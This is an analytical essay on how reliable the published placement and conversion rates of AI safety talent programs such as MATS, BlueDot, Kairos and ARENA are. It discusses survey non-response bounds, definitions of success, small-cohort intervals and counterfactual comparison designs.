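- **Unclear signals.** Nine candidates didn't know which credentials counted. Five people on the hiring side described checks on values that rewarded familiarity with the community, such as having attended its events.
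- **Little feedback.** Seven interviewees said that rejected candidates learn too little to improve.
- **Money.** Three could afford the change themselves but knew others who couldn't. Three had won a career transition grant or a paid fellowship.

Seven of the professionals no longer felt that carrying on was sustainable. Five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it. Those who had been through career transition programs said that a meaningful number of people from their cohorts had given up and gone elsewhere, but they gave no figures.

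The sample can't support a drop-out rate, so seven of 18 doesn't mean that 39% drop out. People who found a safety job easily had little reason to answer an article about how hard it is, while people who gave up early had probably stopped reading about the field. Suppose that 1,000 experienced people had tried to enter and 200 had found it unsustainable. If 3.5% of those 200 and 1.4% of the other 800 had come forward, the team would have met about seven people who found it unsustainable and 11 who didn't. The result would have been the same if 600 had found it unsustainable, and 1.2% of them and 2.8% of the other 400 had come forward. The true rate could therefore be 20%, 60% or something else.

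The team also didn't separate people who had succeeded from those who were still trying, and it asks whether doing so would change the findings. The interviews help identify obstacles but provide very little evidence of how common each one is, or whether removing it would get more people hired.

### How many people apply for each job

One organisation in the same interviews had received 670 applications for one special projects job, and others reported hundreds for a single role. In an older, undated forum discussion, commenters mentioned an Open Philanthropy job that drew more than 1,200. The applicant who eventually got three acceptances said the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, had told them it could take only 20 of 600 applicants.

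These counts overstate the competition. One commenter was sure that over 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were nonsense or took almost no effort. AI has since made applying easier. Recruiters told the interviewers about résumés tailored too closely to the job description to be genuine, and about candidates who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Serious candidates also apply for many jobs, so 670 applications for each of ten jobs could come from far fewer than 6,700 people.

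The team's first article drew on seven interviews and one written reply from people inside organisations. Several of them said that open hiring rounds for generalists had produced few applications. They may have meant few usable ones, or applicants may concentrate on the best-known employers.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of AI safety postings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. That is about 1,200 postings a year. Żurek (2026) reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026. If those numbers are roughly right, there are about two graduating fellows for every advertised job, not counting job seekers who didn't do a fellowship.

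The real ratio could be better or worse than two to one. The field is growing, so a three-year average probably understates current vacancies, and employers fill some jobs without advertising them. Some fellows are students who don't want a job yet, and others do two fellowships and are counted twice. But many of the postings are for people with far more experience than a typical fellow.

*AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an analysis of public job listings at eight safety organisations, found that 46% of open roles had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers. The 6% is probably too low. A role counts as accessible only if its title has a word like "junior" or "fellow", or its description asks for no more than two years' experience. Most employers in the sample don't give a number of years, so a job that would suit a strong graduate could easily go uncounted.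 Even if the true share were three times as high, more than four in five advertised jobs would be out of reach for beginners.

Published hiring numbers come mostly from organisations that train people or give out money. Kairos has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12 and aims to reach 18 by the end of the year. MATS planned to double its team by filling more than 40 roles a year, according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Recruiting Lead*. According to Żurek, the funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, while the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tripled. Research organisations employ most of the people fellowships train, but comparable figures for them are hard to find, so there is no way to calculate applications per hire for the whole field.

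### Whom employers say they lack

In late 2025, MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money can't take on many beginners. They hire people who can work alone from the start, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision.

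Some obstacles were outside candidates' control. A few larger organisations had room to supervise more people but couldn't get approval for extra posts. AI companies tend to fill jobs building safety methods into their products with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. That forecast needs some caution, since MATS Research hadn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up.

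Employers said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or only works well under close supervision. This may be one reason so many fellows do an extension before they get a job, and it suggests that some of the "drop-off" at the end of a fellowship happens because employers are waiting for more evidence.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar shortage. The hiring managers wanted people who cared about AI risk and could own and lead work without much help. They were open to candidates without years of safety experience who had done excellent work elsewhere.

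The employers in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) sound less demanding. The 38 leaders of organisations surveyed found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. Several said that, except in technical research, one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough. The two sets of answers are compatible because MATS Research mainly asked about technical research, which is also what most of the fellowships teach.

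By April 2026, Kairos was arguing that the biggest talent gap had shifted from researchers to generalists, meaning people who run operations, manage projects or build organisations. Żurek reports that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. She says the candidates are mostly either junior people committed to AI safety or senior people with no particular commitment to it, while employers want people who are both senior and committed. Research managers, who support and supervise other people's projects, are also scarce.

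The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Żurek warns that her post depends heavily on material from MATS and a few other organisations, and she cites BlueDot's interviews to confirm MATS's findings. Several of the organisations behind these sources also benefit from the shortages they describe. BlueDot's article ends by recommending BlueDot's course, and Kairos runs a residency for generalists. The sources may well be right, but none of them gives the number of unfilled jobs or how long vacancies stay open.

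### People who leave after getting a safety job

No one seems to have published a departure rate for AI safety, meaning the share of people in safety jobs on a given date who have left the field a year or two later.

The closest evidence is a survey by Spencer Greenberg's team, which he described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026. It covered around 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

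The 45% isn't a departure rate, because many people consider leaving a job and stay, and cutting back could mean working four days a week. The survey went to people who were still doing the work, so it would have missed anyone who had already quit. Respondents chose to take part, which probably raises the share with problems, and some worked on causes other than AI.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, published in August 2026, describes one actual departure. Its author spent the summer at Constellation on a residency for generalists. Another resident arrived with good connections in the field and was set on making a big life change for it, but burned out quickly, went back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the safety work they had been doing before. The author doesn't know how common such cases are, and a residency isn't quite a job.

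None of the 18 people in BlueDot Impact's 2022 course who already worked on AI safety seems to have left within two years, but a group that small could have no departures even if the true rate were as high as 15%. They were also unusual, since they had signed up for a beginners' course in a subject they already worked on.

A placement rate that records only whether someone got a job would miss people who later left that job, whether they moved to another safety organisation or left the field. Żurek cites a 2023 post that mentions fast turnover among fund managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. Some of those managers may have stayed in the field.

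### Too few jobs, too few strong candidates or poor matching?

The 2026 interviewers were puzzled that organisations ask for more people, receive hundreds of applications and still leave jobs open for months. The three main explanations predict different figures.

If there are too few jobs, vacancies should fill quickly and employers should regularly reject people they would gladly have hired. The share of alumni living on grants should also grow whenever training programs expand faster than employers do. Some of the evidence fits. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, and MATS partly blamed unemployment in its 2024 extension group on there being fewer positions than interested researchers. But jobs also stay open for months, which wouldn't happen if jobs were the only thing in short supply.

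If too few candidates reach the required level, we would expect vacancies to stay open however many people apply, most applicants to fail the work tests, and experienced people to get jobs much sooner than beginners. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. The ARENA rounds with the most confirmed jobs also admitted the most people with safety experience. Żurek, drawing on unpublished research, says many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. MATS is an exception, since its mentors ranked 63 more people for summer 2026 than it made offers to.

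If poor matching keeps good candidates out of open jobs, personal contacts should matter a lot, and similar employers should judge the same person differently. Contributors to the team's first article said they most often hired through a personal connection. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who picked up enough context within weeks and was very effective. GovAI says in its job advertisement *Hiring Manager* that rising application numbers have left it short of capacity to vet people. Kairos thinks the lack of good channels for sharing leads on promising people has become a major bottleneck, and it is piloting a shared database to fix this.

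Matching is also the explanation rejected candidates are most likely to prefer, and most of the people interviewed in 2026 were candidates. Referrals could dominate hiring because employers overlook good candidates they don't know, or because a colleague's recommendation predicts performance better than a written application. The interviews don't show which explanation is right.

The best explanation probably depends on the job. Junior research jobs seem to be scarce because each one needs a supervisor and there are too few senior people. If so, training more juniors would put more people on grants and lower the conversion rate, even if the programs were as good as before. Employers seem to have the posts and the money to hire generalists, so better vetting and more training for mid-career people could make a bigger difference there.

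## How far off could the published rates be?

The 2024 MATS survey reported a rate of 78%, but 54% of alumni didn't answer, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. Loose definitions and self-reporting tend to raise a rate, while checking early whether people have jobs tends to lower it. Searches of public profiles can raise or lower it. In cohorts of 10 to 20 people, chance alone can move a rate by 20 points.

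### People who didn't answer

MATS heard from 72 of about 157 alumni, and 56 of the 72 were working on AI safety. The other 85 might all have left the field or might all be working in it, so the worst-case bounds on the share of all alumni working on AI safety are 56 ÷ 157, or 36%, and (56 + 85) ÷ 157, or 90%. The survey also found that 35 of the 72 were working or interning on alignment or control, which gives bounds of 22% and 76%.

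The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people who didn't answer, so anyone can calculate the bounds for a survey with a published response rate.

| Survey | Answered | Published rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS 2024, any safety work | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS 2024, working or interning | 72 of about 157 | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| MATS spring 2024 extension, full-time safety work | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |
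| AI Safety Camp, camp was pivotal | 24 of 249 | 17% | 2% | 92% |
| TARA, fellowship or safety role within a year | 15 of 19 | 60% | 47% | 68% |

The last row assumes that all 15 graduates TARA tracked came from its first cohort.

The true rates are probably well inside these limits, because either extreme would require everyone who didn't reply to have had the same outcome. People fail to answer surveys for many reasons, such as a new email address or a busy month at work. Some alumni with poor outcomes did reply to MATS, including one who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

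Still, people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it. If the 85 had worked on AI safety at half the respondents' rate, the figure for all alumni would be 57%. The late responses give some evidence about the rest. Two of the people who answered late worked on AI capabilities, compared with one of the 72 who answered in time. MATS didn't report how many people were late, but even if there were 20, 10% of them would have worked on capabilities, against 1.4% of the main group. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is in the expected direction.

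The newer MATS figure, 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026, suggests a smaller error. If it also held for the first four programs, about 62 of the 85 missing people (73%) would be in the field, nearly as high a share as among those who replied. But most of the alumni it covers attended later programs, and MATS probably counted them differently.

A low response rate doesn't always distort a survey's results. Generation (2024), a charity that trains people for jobs in 14 countries, had a 41% response rate to its alumni survey and reported that the results were in line with third-party assessments. This is reassuring, but the claim is the charity's own, and its graduates, unlike those of AI safety programs, aren't trying to enter one small field.

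MATS could narrow its range a lot by following up a random sample. Staff would draw 20 of the 85 names, then email, call and look up those people until they knew what nearly all of them were doing. The sample has to be random because a general reminder would mostly get replies from the keenest of the remaining alumni.

Suppose that 12 of the 20 were working on AI safety. The best estimate for the 85 would then be 60%, or 51 people. That would bring the total to 107 of 157 alumni, or 68%. A sample of 20 could be unrepresentative by chance, so the estimate needs a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples. For 12 out of 20, the interval runs from 39% to 78%, which would put the figure for all alumni between 57% and 78%. That range is 21 points wide instead of 54. If MATS instead got 22 more volunteers to fill in the survey, the response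 rate would rise to 60%, but the worst-case bounds would still be 40 points apart.

### What counts as success

Among the 18 fellows MATS reached after its spring 2024 extension, the share counted as working in AI safety in a single month ranges from 6% to 83%, depending on the definition. One fellow clearly worked at a technical safety organisation, which is 6%. Adding the fellow who had probably co-founded one makes it 11%. Adding the four doctoral students, if all were working on safety, makes it 33%, and adding the six independent researchers makes it 67%. MATS also found that 83% were doing at least some safety work.

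In the larger 2024 survey, counting independent research also raises the rate, from 49% to 78%. BlueDot Impact's rate could vary even more, because the organization doesn't define "impactful roles."

A strict definition can also leave people out. Kairos counted only people at organisations it considers "mission-aligned", which it calls a relatively high bar. That might exclude someone who tests AI systems for safety at a hospital or an ordinary university, so the count of about 80 is probably too low. The strict definition does make it easier to know what each of the 80 is doing.

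### Searching public profiles

A search of LinkedIn and personal websites misses some people who work in AI safety and wrongly counts others, such as a "trust and safety" manager who removes spam at a social media company.

How much search errors distort a published rate depends on the true rate. Suppose a search finds 90% of the people who work in AI safety and wrongly counts 5% of everyone else. If 400 of 1,000 former participants work in the field, the search finds 360 of them and wrongly counts 30 others, so it reports 39% instead of 40%. If only 100 work in the field, it finds 90 and wrongly counts 45 others, so it reports 13.5% instead of 10%. Searches with these error rates are therefore most likely to overstate the rates for introductory courses, because most participants in those courses never enter the field.

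A manual check like the one Kairos did removes most false matches but can't recover the people the search missed. In the example with 100 people, a perfect manual check would leave 90, or 9%.

BlueDot Impact's study of the 2022 course was more exposed to false matches because it looked for "signs of AI safety-motivated work", including blog posts. BlueDot also had survey answers from some of the same people. It could compare those answers with its search results to see how often the search was wrong about someone, then use that error rate to correct the count for everyone else. It hasn't published such a comparison.

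### When the count takes place

The TARA figures suggest that a check on the last day can miss many of the people who later get a role. A check after six months also counts people on short grants and extensions, and a check after two years better shows who stayed.

The wording of the question also matters. TARA counted people who had secured a role within a year, while BlueDot counted people who were working in the field at the time. The share of graduates who have ever had a safety job can only rise over time, but the share who have one now can fall. Suppose 40 out of 100 graduates find a safety job in their first year. In the second year, 15 others find one and 10 of the first group leave the field. After two years, a program could truthfully report that 55% have had a safety job or that 45% have one.

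Recent cohorts also pull averages down, because their members have had less time to publish. The analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey covers 106 of the 123 respondents. Of those 106, 68 (64%) had published something since the program, but only 12 of the 33 from the two newest cohorts had. Excluding those two cohorts raises the rate to 77%, and raises the share with a paper accepted at a leading conference from 33% to 40%.

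Combining recent and older graduates in one rate makes growing programs look as if they are getting worse. Suppose that 30% of fellows have a safety job six months after leaving and 60% have one after two years. A program with 50 graduates at each stage would report 45%. If it doubled the newer cohort to 100, it would report 40%, even though its fellows did as well as before.

The newest cohorts can also push a rate up, because a fellow who is still on a stipend is working on AI safety by definition. MATS's survey listed 32 of those 33 recent respondents at safety organisations. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to check every cohort at the same point, such as 12 months after the last stipend payment, and to publish each cohort's results separately.

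### Small cohorts

Rates for separate cohorts are noisy because the cohorts are small. In a group of 10, one person's decision to go back to university changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

The usual way to show this is a 95% interval. For a rate p in a group of n people, Wilson's formula, a standard method that works well for small groups, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

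where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies it to MATS's two alumni surveys and BlueDot's 2022 cohort.

| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 in one MATS cohort had published | 100% | 51% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 in another had received funding | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 7 of the same 10 had published | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 15 of 20 in a third cohort had published | 75% | 53% to 89% |
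| 56 of 72 in the 2024 survey worked on AI safety | 78% | 67% to 86% |
| 123 of 342 in BlueDot's 2022 cohort worked on it | 36% | 31% to 41% |

With 10 to 20 people, the interval is about 35 to 50 points wide. A program with 15 participants can say roughly whether most or only a few of them found jobs, but not much more.

These intervals account only for chance. The 2024 survey's interval of 67% to 86% assumes that the 72 respondents were a random sample of all alumni. They weren't, so 36% to 90% is a more realistic range. When a program has traced everybody, as IAPS did with its first 12 fellows, the interval instead describes how well their results predict those of similar fellows in later rounds.

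Comparing cohorts is even harder. The 2025 survey analysis reports five outcomes for each of nine cohorts, or 45 percentages, each based on 4 to 20 people. With that many percentages, some will look impressive or alarming by chance. In one cohort, 67% (4 of 6 people) had a paper at a leading conference, compared with 30% (3 of 10) in another, but the intervals overlap heavily.

Small samples can still be informative when the difference is large. Confirmed jobs at ARENA rose from none of 29 participants in the seventh round to six of 26 in the eighth. If the underlying rate had been the same in both rounds, a rise this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, and ARENA's admissions remain a better explanation.

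### Programs reporting on themselves

Nearly all the published rates come from the programs they describe, and those programs need money and applicants. Kairos published its count of about 80 placements in the post where it announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving and advertised for staff. Kairos already had the money, but it covers two years, after which Kairos will presumably need more.

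Published rates are more likely to be off because a program can choose which cohort to feature, when to count and what to call a success. Each of these choices can be defensible. Programs are unlikely to invent placements, because AI safety is a small field in which alumni, employers and funders know each other, and someone would probably notice.

The choice of which cohort to report can change a published rate a lot. Suppose a program has run ten cohorts of 15 people, and every participant had a 60% chance of getting a safety job. The best of the ten cohorts would typically place about 12 people, or 80%. If the program advertised that cohort, it would overstate its usual result by 20 percentage points, even though the figure was accurate. A program may also have an innocent reason to feature one cohort. Constellation's 80% is for Astra's first round, which has had the longest time to produce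 results.

The best argument for trusting the programs is that some of them publish information that makes them look worse. MATS published the response rate needed to calculate the worst-case bounds. It also asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of their outcomes and published the critical answers. One former machine learning engineer thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another alumnus said MATS had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community. The 2025 survey analysis includes a warning near the top about who chose to reply.

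MATS also corrected its capabilities figure publicly, which is better than changing it quietly. But the correction made the program look better, and staff at any program have more reason to recheck a result that looks bad than one that looks good, so a mistake in a program's favour could easily go unnoticed.

MATS also promised in 2024 to share where its alumni had ended up, but it has apparently not published a breakdown by employer or type of work since. An anonymized table of job types would make the 75% figure more credible than another survey would.

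It seems reasonable to trust the programs' counts, such as how many people took part or answered, and to be more careful with percentages on recruitment pages. Those pages have little room for caveats, and their writers have little reason to add any.

### Shared tracking

A database shared by many programs would fix some of these errors. Kairos is building one called Talent Commons and piloting it with several organisations in the US. It will hold information about people who have taken part in programs or applied for jobs, if they consent. They will be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it or opt out.

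Kairos' *Contract Software Engineer*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes the technical plan. The engineer would build a dashboard for participants, a search tool for organisations and a log of who viewed what, and would import records from Airtable, the database service that partner organisations use. The advertisement lists MATS, Horizon, Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours as example users, and Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations* adds GovAI.

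Imported program records would show who started each program, which gives a denominator that doesn't depend on a survey. They could also show that one person had been through BlueDot, SPAR and MATS. Today each program counts that person separately. If the records included dates, anyone with access could check each cohort after the same amount of time.

Talent Commons is less certain to record outcomes. Kairos built it mainly to help employers and programs find promising people, and mentions tracking the impact of programs only as something the platform could support later. The head of talent operations would track placements, but only to improve the matching. Recruiters have little use for a record of someone who has become a teacher, but a conversion rate has to count that person too. To calculate one, the database would need each person's start date, later jobs, type of pay and the date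 this information was last checked, including for people who have left the field.

The database would lack current data on people who opt out or let their profiles go stale, and people who have moved on have the most reason to do either. If 20% opted out, the worst-case bounds for any outcome would be at least 20 points apart, though that is still much narrower than 54 points. Kairos would also be running the database used to measure its own programs, so outside researchers would need some way to check the results.

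A shared database also needs a shared definition of success, which may have to come from a funder. In 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers, including in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk reduction, and received 474 applications. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that applicants monitored their outcomes in widely varying ways, and that staff were considering an internal project to set clearer standards. Staff judged many of the career programs by the number of high-impact career transitions per unit of cost. Unless they corrected for differences in definition, a program that counts a fellowship as a transition would have looked more cost-effective than one that counts only jobs.

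## How many would have entered the field without the program?

Nobody has published a good measurement of this for any AI safety program. BlueDot Impact thinks most of a group of 20 people from its 2022 course would not be working in the field without it. They make up at most 6% of the people offered a place on the course, 36% of whom were working in the field two years later. MATS says it mainly gets people into the field sooner. Neither organization has published a check of its view against what happened to the applicants it rejected.

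### People who were already on their way

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 75 of them work on AI safety a year later. If 60 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the counterfactual effect is 15 people. If 74 would have, the effect is one person. The conversion rate is 75% in both cases. Researchers can't observe how many would have entered the field without the program, so they have to estimate it from similar people who didn't take part.

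Many participants in AI safety programs would probably have entered the field anyway. People apply because they already want the career, and programs then pick the applicants who seem most likely to succeed in it. At least half of the ARENA participants who had a confirmed job on the last day had arranged it before they arrived. A program can therefore have a high conversion rate without affecting whether its participants get jobs in the field.

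Comparing the same people before and after a program doesn't show how many would have entered the field without it. BlueDot's count of participants in the field rose from 18 to 123 over two years, but in that time they also finished degrees, gained experience and saw the release of ChatGPT. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a study of Russian grants in medicine, found that winners' publications and citations rose, but no more than those of rejected applicants. Data from similar contests in four other countries suggested a small benefit, but the study attributes it to the "maturation" of scientists who had already been publishing a lot.

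Jamie Bernardi, who helped run BlueDot's 2022 course, has written that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so organisers will never know which later steps the course caused. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* quotes him approvingly. He is right about any individual participant, but a good comparison group can show how many people in a cohort would have taken those steps anyway.

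### BlueDot Impact's 20 and 85

BlueDot Impact based its estimate on the application forms of the 105 people who moved into the field. The 85 who already wanted to work in AI safety had tentative plans for doing so, while the other 20 had planned a different career or hadn't planned one at all. To judge whether those 20 had needed the course, staff compared their plans with what the 20 did over the next two years and read the answers to the alumni survey.

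Staff credit the course with "most of the 20" in one place and with all 20 in the post's conclusion. If "most" means 11, the rate is 3.2% of the 342 offers, not 5.8%.

The application form is weak evidence for this judgement. Someone who left the career question blank had still applied for a course on AI alignment in early 2022, when few people had heard of the subject, so "no interest" is probably too strong. Without the course, they might have read the same material a year later and ended up in the same job. Staff were also judging their own course, and they already knew what each person had gone on to do. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 20 answered the survey.

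The form could also understate the course's effect, because applicants to an alignment course have a reason to say they want to work on alignment. Some of the 85 might have gone into other work without the course. If one in five would have, the effect rises by 17 people to 37, or 11% of the offers. BlueDot says only that the course helped the 85 find impactful roles sooner and do better in them, without saying how much sooner.

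BlueDot could have tested its estimate by searching the profiles of the 108 applicants it turned down. If 10% of them were in the field, for example, compared with 32% of the accepted people who were new to it, the gap would be 22 percentage points. That would probably be an upper limit on the program's effect, because the rejected applicants were presumably weaker to begin with.

The answer matters a lot for cost-effectiveness. At about £440 a student, the course cost roughly £150,000, if BlueDot counted everyone with an offer as a student. That is about £1,400 for each person who moved into the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

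### What MATS alumni say

In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another 14% said MATS had sped up their publication by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six months. The 78% here is separate from the 78% who were working on AI safety.

The 78% is presumably a share of the 49 respondents (68% of 72) who had published anything, or about 38 people. It can't be a share of all 72 respondents, because that would be 56 people, more than had published. The 38 are just over half of the respondents and a quarter of all alumni.

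MATS doesn't report "possibly" and "probably" separately, though they are very different answers. If the 38 were evenly divided, and "possibly" meant a one in four chance that the publication would never have appeared while "probably" meant three in four, about 19 of the 49 people would have gone without their publication. If nearly all of the 38 chose "possibly", the number would be closer to 10.

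Even a reliable answer about publications would be weak evidence about careers. A paper written with a MATS mentor would not exist without MATS, but its author might have written a different one elsewhere. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI safety. Among survey respondents who had got past a first interview, only 8% said MATS had made no contribution. But MATS could have contributed to a successful job application without being necessary for it.

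Participants are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. One alumnus who had organised two conferences reported that this work probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS, that MATS had sped it up by less than six months, and that MATS had sped it up by more than six months. These answers can't all be true unless they refer to different conferences. Gratitude probably also leads participants to give the program too much credit, and the 54% who didn't reply may have benefited less from it.

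MATS also found that 30% of respondents would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the report's most significant finding, because such motivated people would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but motivated people can still fail to find a way in, and their willingness to work unpaid for mentorship suggests that they couldn't easily get it elsewhere.

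Her audit found that every one of the 17 programs that mentions a counterfactual relies on participants' own accounts, and that none has published a comparison group. ML4Good has since said it aims to include one for its next cohort.

### Getting people in, or getting them in sooner

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, objected to part of the audit in the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. He wrote that MATS mainly aims to accelerate people into AI safety careers, not to be "entirely counterfactual for getting people hired", so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He argued that these applicants would take a job at an organisation such as METR or Apollo Research if they could get one, since MATS pays less and has less prestige. He expects that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

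Kidd's argument shows that MATS was probably the best option its fellows had at the time, but not how soon they would have found a job in the field without it. A fellow two months from being hired and a fellow two years away could both have had no better option that summer.

He also gave examples that go beyond speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says the organisation wouldn't exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland says a research agenda at Timaeus, another safety organisation, would probably have existed anyway, but MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Both are founders looking back on their own success, and MATS chose which examples to quote. But a new organisation can employ many people, so a few true cases like Apollo could matter more than the average effect on everyone else.

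Acceleration and conversion would produce different results in a study that followed similar admitted and rejected applicants for long enough. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of each group working in the field.

| Time since the decision | Admitted | Rejected, if the program only speeds people up | Rejected, if it converts people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 30% | 30% |
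| 2 years | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| 4 years | 75% | 75% | 45% |

After one year, the gap is 30 points whether MATS converts people or only speeds them up. By the fourth year, it is still 30 points if MATS converts people, but has disappeared if it only speeds them up. A study could also measure how long each person took to get a first safety job, which researchers can often work out from public profiles.

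Getting people into the field sooner can be as valuable as recruiting people who would never have joined. If 100 fellows each start a year early, the field gains 100 years of work, the same as if ten such recruits each stay for ten years. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, in which case work done soon is worth more. It also matters more, then, whether MATS saves its fellows a year or two months, and MATS hasn't published an estimate.

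### Would someone else have got the job?

Even if a fellow was hired only because of a program, the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. In that case, the program changed who works in the field but not how much good work gets done. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything on this. The closest she found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that, in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

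MATS may partly help its alumni get jobs that other candidates would have filled. In the 2025 MATS survey, almost as many alumni mentioned a stronger résumé as better skills, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a reference or stronger résumé mostly helps one candidate beat another. These credentials can also save employers time and help them avoid bad hires.

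How much a program adds by placing someone in a job depends on the job. Junior research posts attract plenty of applicants, so someone else could probably have filled many of them. If a program produces a research manager for a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, nearly all of the benefit can be credited to the program. An easy first step toward estimating this would be to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

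### Comparing people on either side of the line

The fairest comparison is between applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected is less fair because a program's best applicants differ from its worst in many ways. If a program admits everyone above a certain score, applicants just above and just below that cutoff should be nearly the same, so any sudden jump in outcomes there is probably due to the program. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

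Comparing people who were narrowly admitted with people who were narrowly rejected works best when selection is noisy, as it seems to be in AI safety. Thomas-Walters cites an exercise in which a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and later reassessed them. The ratings barely moved on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". An assessor who is often wrong by a point can't reliably tell the last person admitted from the first person rejected.

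MATS's summer 2026 selection process had two cutoffs where applicants just above and just below might be compared to estimate the fellowship's effect. In the second stage, a score decided most of who advanced, but comparing applicants around that cutoff would not show the effect. According to the overview by MATS, streams almost never ranked people in the lowest tenths of those who passed, so applicants just above the cutoff had almost as little chance of a place as those just below it.

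The better cutoff is at the end of selection, between the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list. Each stream ranked its own applicants, so there is no single score, and an analyst would have to compare the last people offered a place in each stream with the first people on its waiting list.

A lottery would give more convincing evidence. When a commenter suggested one, Kidd replied that MATS can't waste a cohort, and that mentors, who volunteer their time, decide whom they work with. A small lottery could avoid most of these problems. Mentors could keep their clear favourites, and MATS could toss a coin when a mentor had no real preference between two people for the last place. If MATS filled a third of 126 places this way, it would get 42 matched pairs in a round. Some would still find this unfair, but rankings of applicants are noisy, so chance already plays a part in who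 gets in.

Looking up past applicants' outcomes would be cheaper and wouldn't affect admissions. Programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way. Someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted should judge the outcomes.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line measures a program's effect only on borderline applicants. If most of the program's value comes from its best three participants, the comparison could miss it, although outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The comparison is more useful for deciding whether to add ten places than for deciding whether the program should exist.

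### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that 50% of similar people would enter the field without a program and 70% do with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² = 90 people.

Small effects need far more people.

| Rise in the share who enter the field | People needed in each group |
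|---|---|
| from 50% to 80% | 36 |
| from 50% to 70% | 90 |
| from 50% to 60% | about 385 |

Comparing people who got offers with people on the waiting list in the summer 2026 round of MATS would have about the same statistical power as comparing two groups of 84. That gives a 76% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share entering the field. This calculation includes everyone with an offer, even the clear favourites. With only the 40 people nearest the cutoff on each side, the study could reliably detect only a rise of nearly 30 percentage points or more. A full regression discontinuity analysis usually needs even more people.

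A ten-point effect would still be valuable, and MATS would need about five rounds of this size to detect it, again using everyone. At three rounds a year, this would take less than two years, plus the time needed to see outcomes. ARENA and LASR Labs take about 30 and 15 people at a time, so they would have to pool their data with other programs. The pooled result would show whether programs of this kind work, but not which ones.

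### Rejected applicants who get in later

Many people on a waiting list still get training. Some get a place when others withdraw, and some go to a rival program such as Astra. Others reapply, and about a quarter of the MATS applicants for summer 2026 had applied before.

Suppose a fellowship raises the share who enter the field from 50% to 70%, and 30% of the waiting list later does MATS or something equally helpful. Then 56% of the waiting-list group would enter the field, and the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 14. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 180 people in each group instead of 90.

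Leaving out the latecomers would make the program look better than it is, because they are probably the strongest people on the waiting list. It is safer to keep everyone in the group they were in on the day of the decision, then adjust for how many got training. In this example, dividing 14 points by 0.7 recovers the 20 points.

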